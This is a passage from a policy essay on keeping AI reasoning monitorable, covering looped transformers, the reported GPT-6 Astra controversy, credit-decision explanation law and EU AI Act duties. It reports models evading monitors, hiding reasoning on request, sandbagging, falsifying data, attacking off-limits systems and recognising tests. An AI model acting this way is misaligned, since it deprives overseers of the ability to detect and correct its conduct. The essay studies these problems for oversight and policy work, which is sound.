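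A small experiment also compared models that used the same amount of computation. The models had to work out nested arithmetic expressions without writing any intermediate steps. On the longest expressions, a model with 12 separate layers was right 34.8% of the time, one that ran six layers twice was right 35.1% of the time, and one that ran three layers four times was right 92.2% of the time. Looping didn't help models memorise more facts, since every model stored about two bits per parameter. The large gain was in reasoning without writing, which is awkward for an overseer who relies on written reasoning.

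For ordinary language modelling, looping can lose at equal compute. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimated how many separate layers a repeated layer is worth:

value of *r* passes through a block = *r*^0.46 separate blocks

Looping a block four times improves performance about as much as having 1.9 separate blocks, but takes as much compute as four. Suppose a model uses 220 million parameters once and another 190 million four times. It has 410 million parameters, performs like an unlooped model with about 580 million, and takes about as much compute to train as an unlooped model with a billion. A developer would save money by training the 580-million-parameter unlooped model instead.

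These were dense models. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) found that looped models could match ordinary dense ones if they used a mixture of experts, but an unlooped mixture of experts did better. Two later studies of mixture-of-experts models got results more favourable to looping by redesigning the looped model to fit the same budget.

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that took the same time to train. Loopie has 20 billion parameters and runs each layer twice, while the unlooped model has 30 billion. Loopie does about 42% more work per token in its main layers, but it stores fewer layers, which frees memory and lets each chip process more text at once. It overtook the unlooped model after about 600 billion tokens and was still ahead when the comparison ended at 800 billion. The comparison is fair for training time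 on the researchers' hardware, but Loopie would probably cost more to run, because the memory saving applies only to training.

*SMELT* (2026) has the strictest controls. The researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the model narrower to compensate for the extra work, and added experts to restore the lost parameters. The looped and unlooped models then matched to within about 4% on computation per token, total parameters and the memory they needed for earlier text. With a training budget of 10²⁰ operations, the looped design predicted text as accurately as the unlooped one with 6.8% to 10.0% less computation. At 10²¹ operations, it needed 14.7% to 18.0% less.

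A developer that ruled out this design would therefore need about 7% to 11% more computation at the smaller budget and 17% to 22% more at the larger one. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% intervals for the saving at the larger budget run from 8% to 28%. Frontier training runs are thousands of times larger, and *SMELT*'s projection to only ten times the larger budget has intervals from zero to about 50%.

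### Where more loops stop helping

In most of these experiments, extra passes soon stop improving the model. If each one kept helping, the performance lost to a limit on unwritten reasoning would grow over time. Zhu and colleagues trained their final Ouro models with four passes and then tested them with one to eight. The table gives scores out of 100 on MMLU and on a set of olympiad problems.

| Passes | 1.4B base model, MMLU | 1.4B reasoning model, olympiad problems | 2.6B reasoning model, olympiad problems |
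|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

Performance may have declined after four or five passes only because the models weren't trained with more. Huginn, which was trained with a varying number of passes, benefited from more. On a set of hard science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues suggest that extra passes help the model reason about information in the prompt.

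When researchers account for the resources each pass uses, they usually choose two passes. *SMELT* found that three or four passes did worse than two because the model had to be narrower to stay within budget. Loopie's developers also found that the second pass brought the largest benefit relative to adding ordinary layers. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that Raschka describes, stopped at two because further passes improved the model only slightly and made training slower and less stable.

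Two results suggest that the best number of passes could rise. *Parcae* (2026) finds that, for a fixed number of parameters, developers with larger training budgets should increase both the data and the number of passes. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) adds loops to models after their main training. Three passes gave the best balance, at twice the usual computation, and the benefit levelled off beyond five. With added loops, a 4-billion-parameter model outscored an 8-billion-parameter model without them. A company that promised an unlooped architecture before training could therefore add loops afterwards, so an auditor should check the released model as well as the original design.

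This evidence favours a limit on depth over a ban on looping. *SMELT*'s recipe turns 12 layers into 18 layer-steps, which increases the possible length of unwritten reasoning by only about half. A rule that allowed up to twice the depth of a comparable ordinary model would permit this design and still exclude one with dozens of passes. A complete ban would give up the efficiency gain to prevent a fairly small increase in depth. But these studies don't measure the benefit of designs that feed latent thoughts back into the model for thousands of steps or store them between conversations, so the loss from ruling those out remains unknown.

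Avoiding loops also saves some engineering work. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight passes, but training became unstable, so they cut the number to four. They then tried reinforcement learning, which brought no significant improvement, partly because fast text-generation software is designed for models in which every token takes the same path, while Ouro can stop looping early. Geiping and colleagues abandoned two large training runs before the third worked. In the first, the model came to represent every token the same way, and in the second it learned to ignore the results of its earlier passes.

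### The monitorability tax

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo define the "monitorability tax" as the overall cost to the developer of keeping models monitorable, considered against the benefits to society. They worry that developers could get comparable performance more cheaply from models that don't reason in human language. Everyone might then be better off if all developers kept written reasoning, but each would fear falling behind if it did so alone.

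Suppose making a model monitorable is worth £50 million to its developer, because it leads to fewer incidents, and another £200 million to everyone else. If it costs the developer £30 million, the developer has reason to pay without any agreement. If it costs £100 million, society still gains £150 million, but the developer loses £50 million, so it probably won't pay unless an agreement or a law requires it to. If it costs £300 million, the cost exceeds the total benefit, and the money would be better spent on finding ways to read latent reasoning.

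Delaney and colleagues argue that the size of the tax determines which form of coordination is needed. A voluntary agreement between companies is most plausible when the tax is small, because each company would gain little by breaking it. With a larger tax, companies would have more reason to cheat, and a domestic law might be necessary. That law would still leave foreign competitors free to switch, so a very large tax could require an international agreement. All three options need a way to verify that developers are complying, and their report sketches measures that could work for all of them.

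Some of the recommendations make sense whatever the size of the tax. Developers should improve their tests of monitorability and publish the results with each model. Governments should prepare to verify compliance before they need to. Outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

One of the report's authors now considers the case for preserving written reasoning less clear than when the project began. In the post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, the author still leans towards preserving it but thinks coordination could backfire. The author asks technical researchers to find out how much efficiency latent reasoning would add, and to make readable reasoning more efficient. *SMELT* partly answers the first question, but only for one modest form of looping.

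OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* uses the same term for a cost that involves no change of architecture. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it takes more computing power to run. A developer pays this tax every time someone uses the model, but pays the extra training cost of an unlooped design only once per model. A lender that processes a few thousand applications a month might hardly notice the difference, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of people would.

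### The cost of leaving the design open

An unconstrained design can also be expensive, because a developer may have to rebuild the model later. Suppose a conventional training run costs £10 million, and a more monitorable design costs £11.5 million. If there is a chance *p* that the conventional model will fail a safety review and need replacing with another run at the same price, its expected cost is:

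£10 million × (1 + *p*)

The monitorable design is cheaper on average if it reduces the chance of having to rebuild the model by more than 15 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if the developer also lost sales during the rebuild. No plausible saving on rebuilding would offset the 100-fold penalty of weight-sparse training. The studies of looping and sparsity don't estimate how often models need replacing, so they aren't enough to complete this calculation.

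Researchers have measured both the benefit and the drawback of designing a system to handle requests to delete training data. In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, sharding made deletions much faster on the purchase data with a small loss of accuracy, but on ImageNet it saved little work and accuracy fell sharply. Sharding was worthwhile for the purchase data but not for ImageNet, at least until the researchers started from models already trained on other data.

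## GPT-6 Astra and whether a design commitment survives competition

A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may fall behind one that doesn't, so a commitment to an architecture is worth little if the company drops it when a more efficient design appears. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was the closest thing to a test. OpenAI had publicly said it preferred readable reasoning, but it had not ruled out any design. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-signed the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

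### The report and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source had identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping, according to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

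Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards organisation, wrote that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Adler and several other critics, including Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who pointed out that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened in the Hugging Face incident.

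Pachocki replied within hours, saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the computation depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to architectural changes.

"Within a factor of two" of GPT-4's depth means anywhere from half that depth to double it, so Astra could be four times as deep as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and both would still fit the description. Nobody outside the company could check the figure against a published design.

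Pachocki did not deny that Astra used looping, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI pointed back to Pachocki's post. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues maintained that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Any estimate of the number of loops is guesswork. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests three or four, based on Pachocki's figure and no inside information.

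### What the system card measured

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which contains its own test results, with the model on 3 September. The card reports a substantial decrease in monitorability and better behaviour on most tests of whether the model respects limits set by its users and developers.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
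| Followed such instructions (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it could solve without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted in very hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
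| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI also ran the monitorability tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues had developed. A monitor given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length.

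It didn't close in two sets of tests. One set involved health questions in which the patient expressed an opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the opinion. A lender's model would show the same pattern if an applicant's religion affected the decision while the written reasoning discussed only her debts.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In some cases this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another case, Astra was worse at hiding a violation. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions did worse on Astra than on Sol overall.

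The first two rows of the table measure controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on request. In one test, each model was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told not to think about it in its reasoning. Sol's reasoning named William Clark, an interior secretary under Reagan. Astra's reasoning described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, so a monitor reading it would have learned nothing about how Astra reached the right answer.

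Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had reported that no frontier model it tested scored above 15.4% for controllability. In one small open model, the score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, but Astra's score rose during the same kind of training. OpenAI had promised in March to publish these scores in future system cards, and it did so even when the news was bad. This is modest evidence that a commitment to disclose can survive competition.

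The UK institute's measured increase in unwritten reasoning may be somewhat overstated, because Astra could have seen some of the maths problems in training. The institute could generally still follow Astra's compressed written reasoning, but it did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor while working as an agent.

OpenAI did test this by instructing Astra to evade its monitors. Astra was much better than Sol at keeping incriminating material out of its reasoning. Monitors that could also see its actions caught nearly all the sabotage in most of these tests, although the company's production system sometimes failed to raise its most urgent alert. Deliberate underperformance was harder to detect, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch it reliably.

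The tests found no sign that Astra could hide long, necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The basic argument for monitoring a transformer therefore still held for problems long enough to require written reasoning. But Astra could do far more than Sol before it needed to write its reasoning out.

These results show that passing Hubinger's proposed outcome test would depend heavily on the test's details. Astra might pass if the test used a specialised monitor with access to everything, but fail if it used OpenAI's everyday monitoring. A test of deliberate underperformance would be even harder to pass.

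### Better behaviour and how OpenAI knows about it

OpenAI justified the release mainly by saying that Astra was better aligned than Sol. It called alignment the main way to avoid harm from the model and monitoring an additional layer of protection. It also extended its misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools.

The evidence that Astra behaves better is substantial. OpenAI built some of the tests after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36% for Sol.

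But OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks by reading the models' chains of thought, so a model that wrote less about its intentions might have received fewer flags for the same conduct. The test with the planted system doesn't have this weakness, because it recorded what the models attacked. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from poorer monitoring, though its size is uncertain.

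Astra's reasoning also showed signs of recognising a test more often, in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this exclusion only works if test recognition appears in a model's written reasoning, and Astra writes less of its reasoning down. Apollo found even higher rates of test recognition in its own tests, and did not regard the low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

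Astra's behaviour also varied with its instructions. In the UK institute's simulations of difficult hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded it more explicitly.

### Whether the depth could rise later

Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's figure but replied that the figure was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little more training. He also asked whether Astra's unwritten reasoning was a jump above the trend, and whether the new architecture would make it natural to add much more depth in later models.

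The UK institute's tests partly answered the second question by showing that, without writing, Astra could solve problems more than eight times as long as Sol could. Answering the other two requires information about the design.

One reply to the critics was that looping to a given depth is no worse than stacking layers to the same depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts this, and suggests that the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor because its repeated layers have less freedom. But it still describes looped models in general as more worrying, because developers can add loops when a model is already in use. They can't do that with layers, and extra layers also make an ordinary model slower and more expensive to train.

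Both sides can be right, because one describes Astra as released and the other describes what might follow. The experiments on smaller models suggest that extra loops soon add too little to justify the computation, which would reduce the incentive to add them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this holds for Astra. A useful commitment would therefore have to cover both the greatest depth at which a model works well and the depth at which the company currently runs it.

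### What caused the decline

OpenAI said in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain the change in controllability, but this statement did not cover Astra's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI was also fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text by grading it.

Pachocki's figure doesn't rule out architecture as a cause of that. A rough estimate is that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of problem a model can solve without writing, so an increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take about 2.3 times as many layers. Astra could be that much deeper than Sol and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4. The estimate is uncertain, especially for loops, so this calculation shows only what is possible.

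Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, prefers a simpler explanation for the shorter reasoning. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable. Greater capability may explain why Astra writes less, but it doesn't explain why Astra can fill its reasoning with irrelevant text on request.

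Pachocki had promised a fuller account, and on 10 November OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which he co-wrote. The study considers the two abilities separately. Models get better at reasoning without writing when their initial training teaches them to predict text more accurately, and after "some architectural changes". Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make them better at controlling their reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

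The study supports Pachocki's claim that the decline has causes other than architecture, but qualifies it by including architecture among the causes. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with better initial training can do more without writing out their reasoning, and asks all frontier companies to publish how the two are related in their own models. The post, dated 5 December, still described Astra only as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

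This suggests that a limit on depth alone may not be enough to protect monitorability. Such a limit restricts how many steps a model can take without writing, but better training lets the model do more in the same number of steps. If Pachocki's figure is right, OpenAI stayed within a fairly tight limit and monitorability still fell. The limit may still have helped, because monitorability might have fallen much further without it.

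### A preference without a threshold

Neither Korbak and colleagues nor the Frontier Model Forum had set a maximum depth or a minimum level of monitorability, though Adler's charge assumes that such a limit existed. Pachocki, Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo had all signed the 2025 paper, but a year later they disagreed about whether OpenAI had acted consistently with it.

Some researchers did believe in a stricter norm. As Hashim explains, they thought no company should take even a small step that weakened written reasoning to improve performance. If the report about looping was accurate, Adler had good reason to think OpenAI had broken that norm. But it is hard to hold a company to a rule that nobody wrote down, and Pachocki could reasonably argue that a shallow loop was consistent with the rule's purpose.

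OpenAI has a clearer commitment about training, which is not to grade the reasoning text of its frontier models directly. It has accidentally broken this one. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern caused by the lapse. Because the commitment was specific, everyone could agree that OpenAI had broken it.

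The system card comes closer to setting a threshold for monitorability. OpenAI says it will not accept further deterioration "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't say where the limit is. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a future model has exceeded it, and staff who want to delay a release have no agreed figure to cite.

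AI companies have commercial reasons to break an unwritten design commitment. Kahn reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The best-controlled comparison found a saving of less than 20%, but even that would matter to a company with OpenAI's computing bills. Hiding part of the reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it.

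Several experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent it set. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". Such a standard would have to address the dial and models that become harder to monitor without any change in design.

Pachocki also doubts that companies can manage this alone. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published three days after Astra's release, he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, summarises Pachocki's position as a promise that OpenAI will hold back further scaling if necessary, and a warning that companies need outside enforcement to keep them to formal safety standards.

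### Developments at other laboratories

Google has the same problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an even stronger ability to control its reasoning, which nobody noticed at first because the test did not exist when Google released the model. Cheng also quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning, the share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that pressure.

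Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 also does more without writing, and the UK institute has seen a similar trend in its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

So far, companies have responded more with new kinds of monitoring than with limits on design. In September, Mowshowitz complained in *Astra is hard to monitor* that OpenAI had no promising backup plan and used no other methods that look inside the model. By 29 October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described an internal system whose first layer consisted of activation probes. A joint commitment to transparent architectures, of the kind Shah and Dragan suggested, was still a proposal when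 Davies and Bearman discussed it in November.

Outsiders can test a model's behaviour more easily than its design. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the data from their tests, and code for scoring the results, with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. But a tester also needs to see the model's reasoning. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, and the UK institute found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from some long runs with Astra.

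### What developers must tell the EU

European regulators can find out more about a model's design than the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and number of parameters, and give this information to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Office must protect trade secrets, so a developer can comply without telling its competitors how the model works.

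A voluntary code of practice also calls for a report on each of the most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, argues that under the code, the monitorability reporting requested in the 2025 paper becomes a filing to the AI Office.

These duties could let the regulator, at least, find out whether Astra loops. They don't set a maximum depth, and a general description of an architecture need not include the maximum number of loops. The AI Office would have to ask for that number, and for test results at that depth, to answer Greenblatt's question about the dial.

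## Who chooses the questions, and what the law already requires

In some fields, legislators chose an audit question decades ago, and developers have had time to design for it. US lenders, for example, have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The objection that nobody can list the right questions in advance is therefore weaker in these fields, but some questions are hard to foresee. Before looped models looked commercially useful, few auditors would have thought to ask how far a company could turn up a model's depth.

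### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex and several other characteristics. It also entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, these must be the principal reasons for the refusal, so a lender can't just say that an applicant fell short of the minimum score. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and that applicants could improve their credit or correct a mistake.

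This is an attribution question about which factors led to the refusal. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. It also doesn't have to answer the counterfactual question of what would have led to approval.

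The interpretation accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 38 |
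| Existing debts | 30 | 38 | 55 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | 18 |

Her largest shortfall is on income (15 points) compared with applicants who barely passed, but on debts (25 points) compared with applicants in general. Her letter could lawfully list either one first.

In Circular 2022-03 (Federal Register, 2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied the rule to complex algorithms. It concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding one's own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB said that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate the model, and warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. Rudin had made much the same objection to explaining black boxes, but a lender that ignores it in this setting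 could break the law.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circular was a policy statement that created no legal duties of its own, and the bureau's April 2026 revision of Regulation B concerned other provisions. A lender with an opaque model therefore still has to give accurate reasons, but the regulator no longer explicitly warns that the lender may need a different model.

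Regulation B sets the question a lender's system must answer but leaves the system's design to the lender. McBurnett (2019), in *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, quotes the Federal Reserve as saying that the regulation "neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis".

### Equifax's constrained network

The credit-reporting company Equifax wanted to use neural networks for credit scores and still produce reason codes, the industry's name for the main factors that lowered a person's score. Reason codes are easy to produce with a traditional scorecard because a given change in a variable has the same effect on every applicant's score. In an example from Miller (2020), in *Explainable AI in practice*, moving from the base category of a variable to the first, second or third band adds 40, 60 or 75 points. In a more flexible model, the same move might raise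 one person's score and lower another's.

Equifax responded by making the network monotonic, so raising a given input can move the score in only one direction. Miller explains that Equifax's NeuroDecision technology does this by eliminating negative paths through the network. A path's effect depends on the product of the weights along it. Suppose the number of years since an applicant's last missed payment affects the score through two paths. One has weights of 2 and 3, so it adds 6 points per year when its unit is active. The other has weights of 1 and −4, so it subtracts 4 points per year when its unit is active. An extra year raises the score by 2 points if both units are active, but lowers it by 4 if only the second is. Which units are active depends on the rest of the application, so a longer clean record could raise or lower the score. Removing the second path ensures that an extra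 year never lowers it.

*Optimizing Neural Networks For Risk Assessment*, an Equifax patent application by Turner and McBurnett, describes adjusting a network repeatedly until every input has this property, then using the network to generate the codes. One way to generate them is to set each input in turn to its best value, leave the others unchanged and see how far the score rises. If an applicant scores 580 and would score 640 with the best payment record, 610 with the lowest debts and 590 with the longest residence, her payment record is the first reason and her debts are the second.

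Because the model is monotonic, each input's best value is always at one end of its range, so the lender needs only one extra run per input for this calculation. Monotonicity also means that no factor on the list can have been helping her. To check whether five particular inputs guaranteed her refusal, an auditor can set all the others to their best values and run the model once. If the model still refuses her, no other combination of those values would have changed the result. For an ordinary network with 25 other yes-or-no inputs, checking every combination took 33.5 million runs.

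Equifax's slides, *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024), describe such models as explainable by design, with no need for approximations. The company's earlier *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) reports that a proxy model, which stands in for the network, gave illogical explanations that would mislead consumers. Equifax sells the constrained network, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive, but the theoretical advantage doesn't depend on the company's tests.

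The guarantee covers little beyond the direction of each input's effect. The size of that effect can still depend on all the other inputs, and the units inside the network have no labels. Paying off a debt and waiting a year might each add 10 points alone but 50 together, which a list of separate reasons wouldn't show. A monotonic factor can also act as a proxy for race. Reason codes also don't show which past loans shaped the weights.

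The developer also sets the direction in which an input can move the prediction. Suppose people who use a little of their credit limit repay more reliably than people who use none or nearly all of it. A network restricted to one direction can't learn this from a single measure of credit use. Its reason code would accurately describe how the model used that measure, but would mislead readers about how credit use relates to risk.

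Equifax's *Summer of AI* (2019) went further and said that a consumer who responds well to the explanations will improve their score. Monotonicity guarantees this only if nothing else gets worse, which wasn't true of the applicant who had to move to another city for a better-paid job.

This is still a clear case of a question shaping a design, but the method needs inputs with a natural order, such as years or pounds. The lender's language model reads covering letters, which have no such order. The lender could use one model to extract facts from the letter and pass them to a monotonic network. This would explain the score, but not how the first model read the letter.

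### The EU's three duties

The EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models came up earlier, has a separate set of requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or help to choose between job candidates. Three of its articles imply audit questions:

| Duty | Question it implies | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | What happened while the system was running, and when did something go wrong? | Mainly records, since the system must be able to log events automatically |
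| Human oversight (Article 14) | Is the system working properly, and should someone override or stop it? | The system's design and interface, without prescribing a model architecture |
| Explanation (Article 86) | What part did the system play in this decision, and what were the decision's main elements? | The answer owed to the affected person, with no explicit limit on the model |

Article 12 requires systems to log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies minimum log contents for remote biometric identification but not for lending. A lender could log times, versions and verdicts, but not the letters its model had read. Such a log might show that refusals doubled after an update, but no one could use it to rerun an individual application.

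Article 14 comes closest to constraining the model. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes noticing malfunctions, interpreting outputs correctly and not trusting the system too much. A readable architecture would help with all of this. But a developer can instead try to comply by providing warnings, training and a stop button, and the article doesn't require that an overseer be able to trace a verdict through the network.

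Article 86 gives the refused applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Her claim is therefore against the lender, which may need the model's developer to supply the answer. The article doesn't expressly entitle her to know what would have changed the outcome. Brännström and colleagues argue that an explanation could count as meaningful when it settles the questions a person in her position legitimately needs answered, though they offer this as a structural condition, not an interpretation of the law.

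The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for all three duties. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements, including Articles 12 and 14, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its starting date appears unchanged. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed, so an applicant may struggle to rely on it before December 2027.

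### The same tool in three hiring processes

None of these articles specifies who needs to know what. In their October 2026 paper on transparency as answerability, Brännström and colleagues start from the people involved and the responsibilities they had before any AI was introduced. In the municipality they studied, they identified five roles: candidate, recruiter, hiring manager, human resources manager and appeals assessor. They drew up 24 example questions for these roles, using documents and more than ten hours of interviews. A candidate may want to know what would have changed her result, while a hiring manager has to be able to justify choosing one candidate over another.

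Each role also has two kinds of access. Structural access is what a person knows about how the process works, such as which steps exist and what feeds into them. Operational access is what the person can see of actual cases, such as scores and logs.

In the formal account, a question is a set of possible descriptions of the system, and a person can answer it fully if what she has access to fits exactly one of them. For example, the tool uses candidates' CVs in its scoring only if a path leads from the CV to the score. The developers left that path out, so the structure alone answers the question. But the tool has three automatic scoring methods and sends a minority of candidates to human scorers, so even someone with a perfect diagram of it would need a particular candidate's record to tell whether a machine scored them.

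Under this account, a recruiter who knows six factors that feed into a score can't treat them as an explanation if there is also a seventh path that nobody has described, because that path might override them. A concept bottleneck with a side channel has the same problem.

The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and produces a ranked list. Brännström and colleagues compared three ways the municipality could use it:

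- In the minimal version, the tool takes applications and filters out people who lack a mandatory requirement. Staff fully assess everyone else.
- In the assessment version, the tool's scores and ranking replace the separate scores that the recruiter and hiring manager used to give. The two still meet to choose a shortlist.
- In the full version, candidates above a threshold go straight to personality tests and interviews. The tool excludes everyone else without any person having considered them.

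The tool itself is identical in all three, but the staff can answer different questions:

| Question | Minimal | Assessment | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Partly | Partly for the top group, no for the rest |
| Hiring manager: can I justify this candidate over the others? | Yes | Partly | Partly, within the top group |
| Appeals assessor: what was the decision based on? | Yes, with help from other roles | Partly | Partly |
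| Appeals assessor: do the logs show that staff followed the procedure? | No | Partly | Partly |

In the minimal version, the recruiter can explain a rejection because she scored the candidate herself. In the assessment version, she goes into the meeting with no opinion of her own. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, while challenging it means reading each candidate's detailed scores. An audit of the tool's accuracy or bias would not reveal this difference, because it would give the same result in all three versions.

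More automation made some questions harder to answer and others, such as the one in the last row, easier. Staff had kept no proper record of their selection meetings, so an appeals assessor couldn't tell from the old logs whether they had followed the procedure. Software scores leave at least a partial record.

Brännström and colleagues also imagine an appeal from a candidate who gave hostile answers to two early questions and excellent ones to the next 16, but got low scores throughout. The software scores each answer separately, so the early hostility shouldn't have affected the later scores, whereas human scorers take earlier answers into account. The low scores might make sense if the assessor could see that a person had given them, but the tool's output didn't show that.

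This complicates the case for fixing the audit questions before designing the system. A developer can build a tool that records every score and still not know whether a recruiter can defend a rejection, because that depends on a hiring process the developer doesn't control. The customer therefore has to help choose the questions, and the relevant architecture includes the customer's meetings and forms.

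The paper gives a method for finding out which questions a system can answer, but not for deciding which ones people ought to ask. The researchers used the interviewed staff's professional responsibilities as a stand-in for their full legal obligations, and they report that many organisations struggle to say what their obligations are. The ratings come from a single case, and one of the researchers co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to carry out the assessment.

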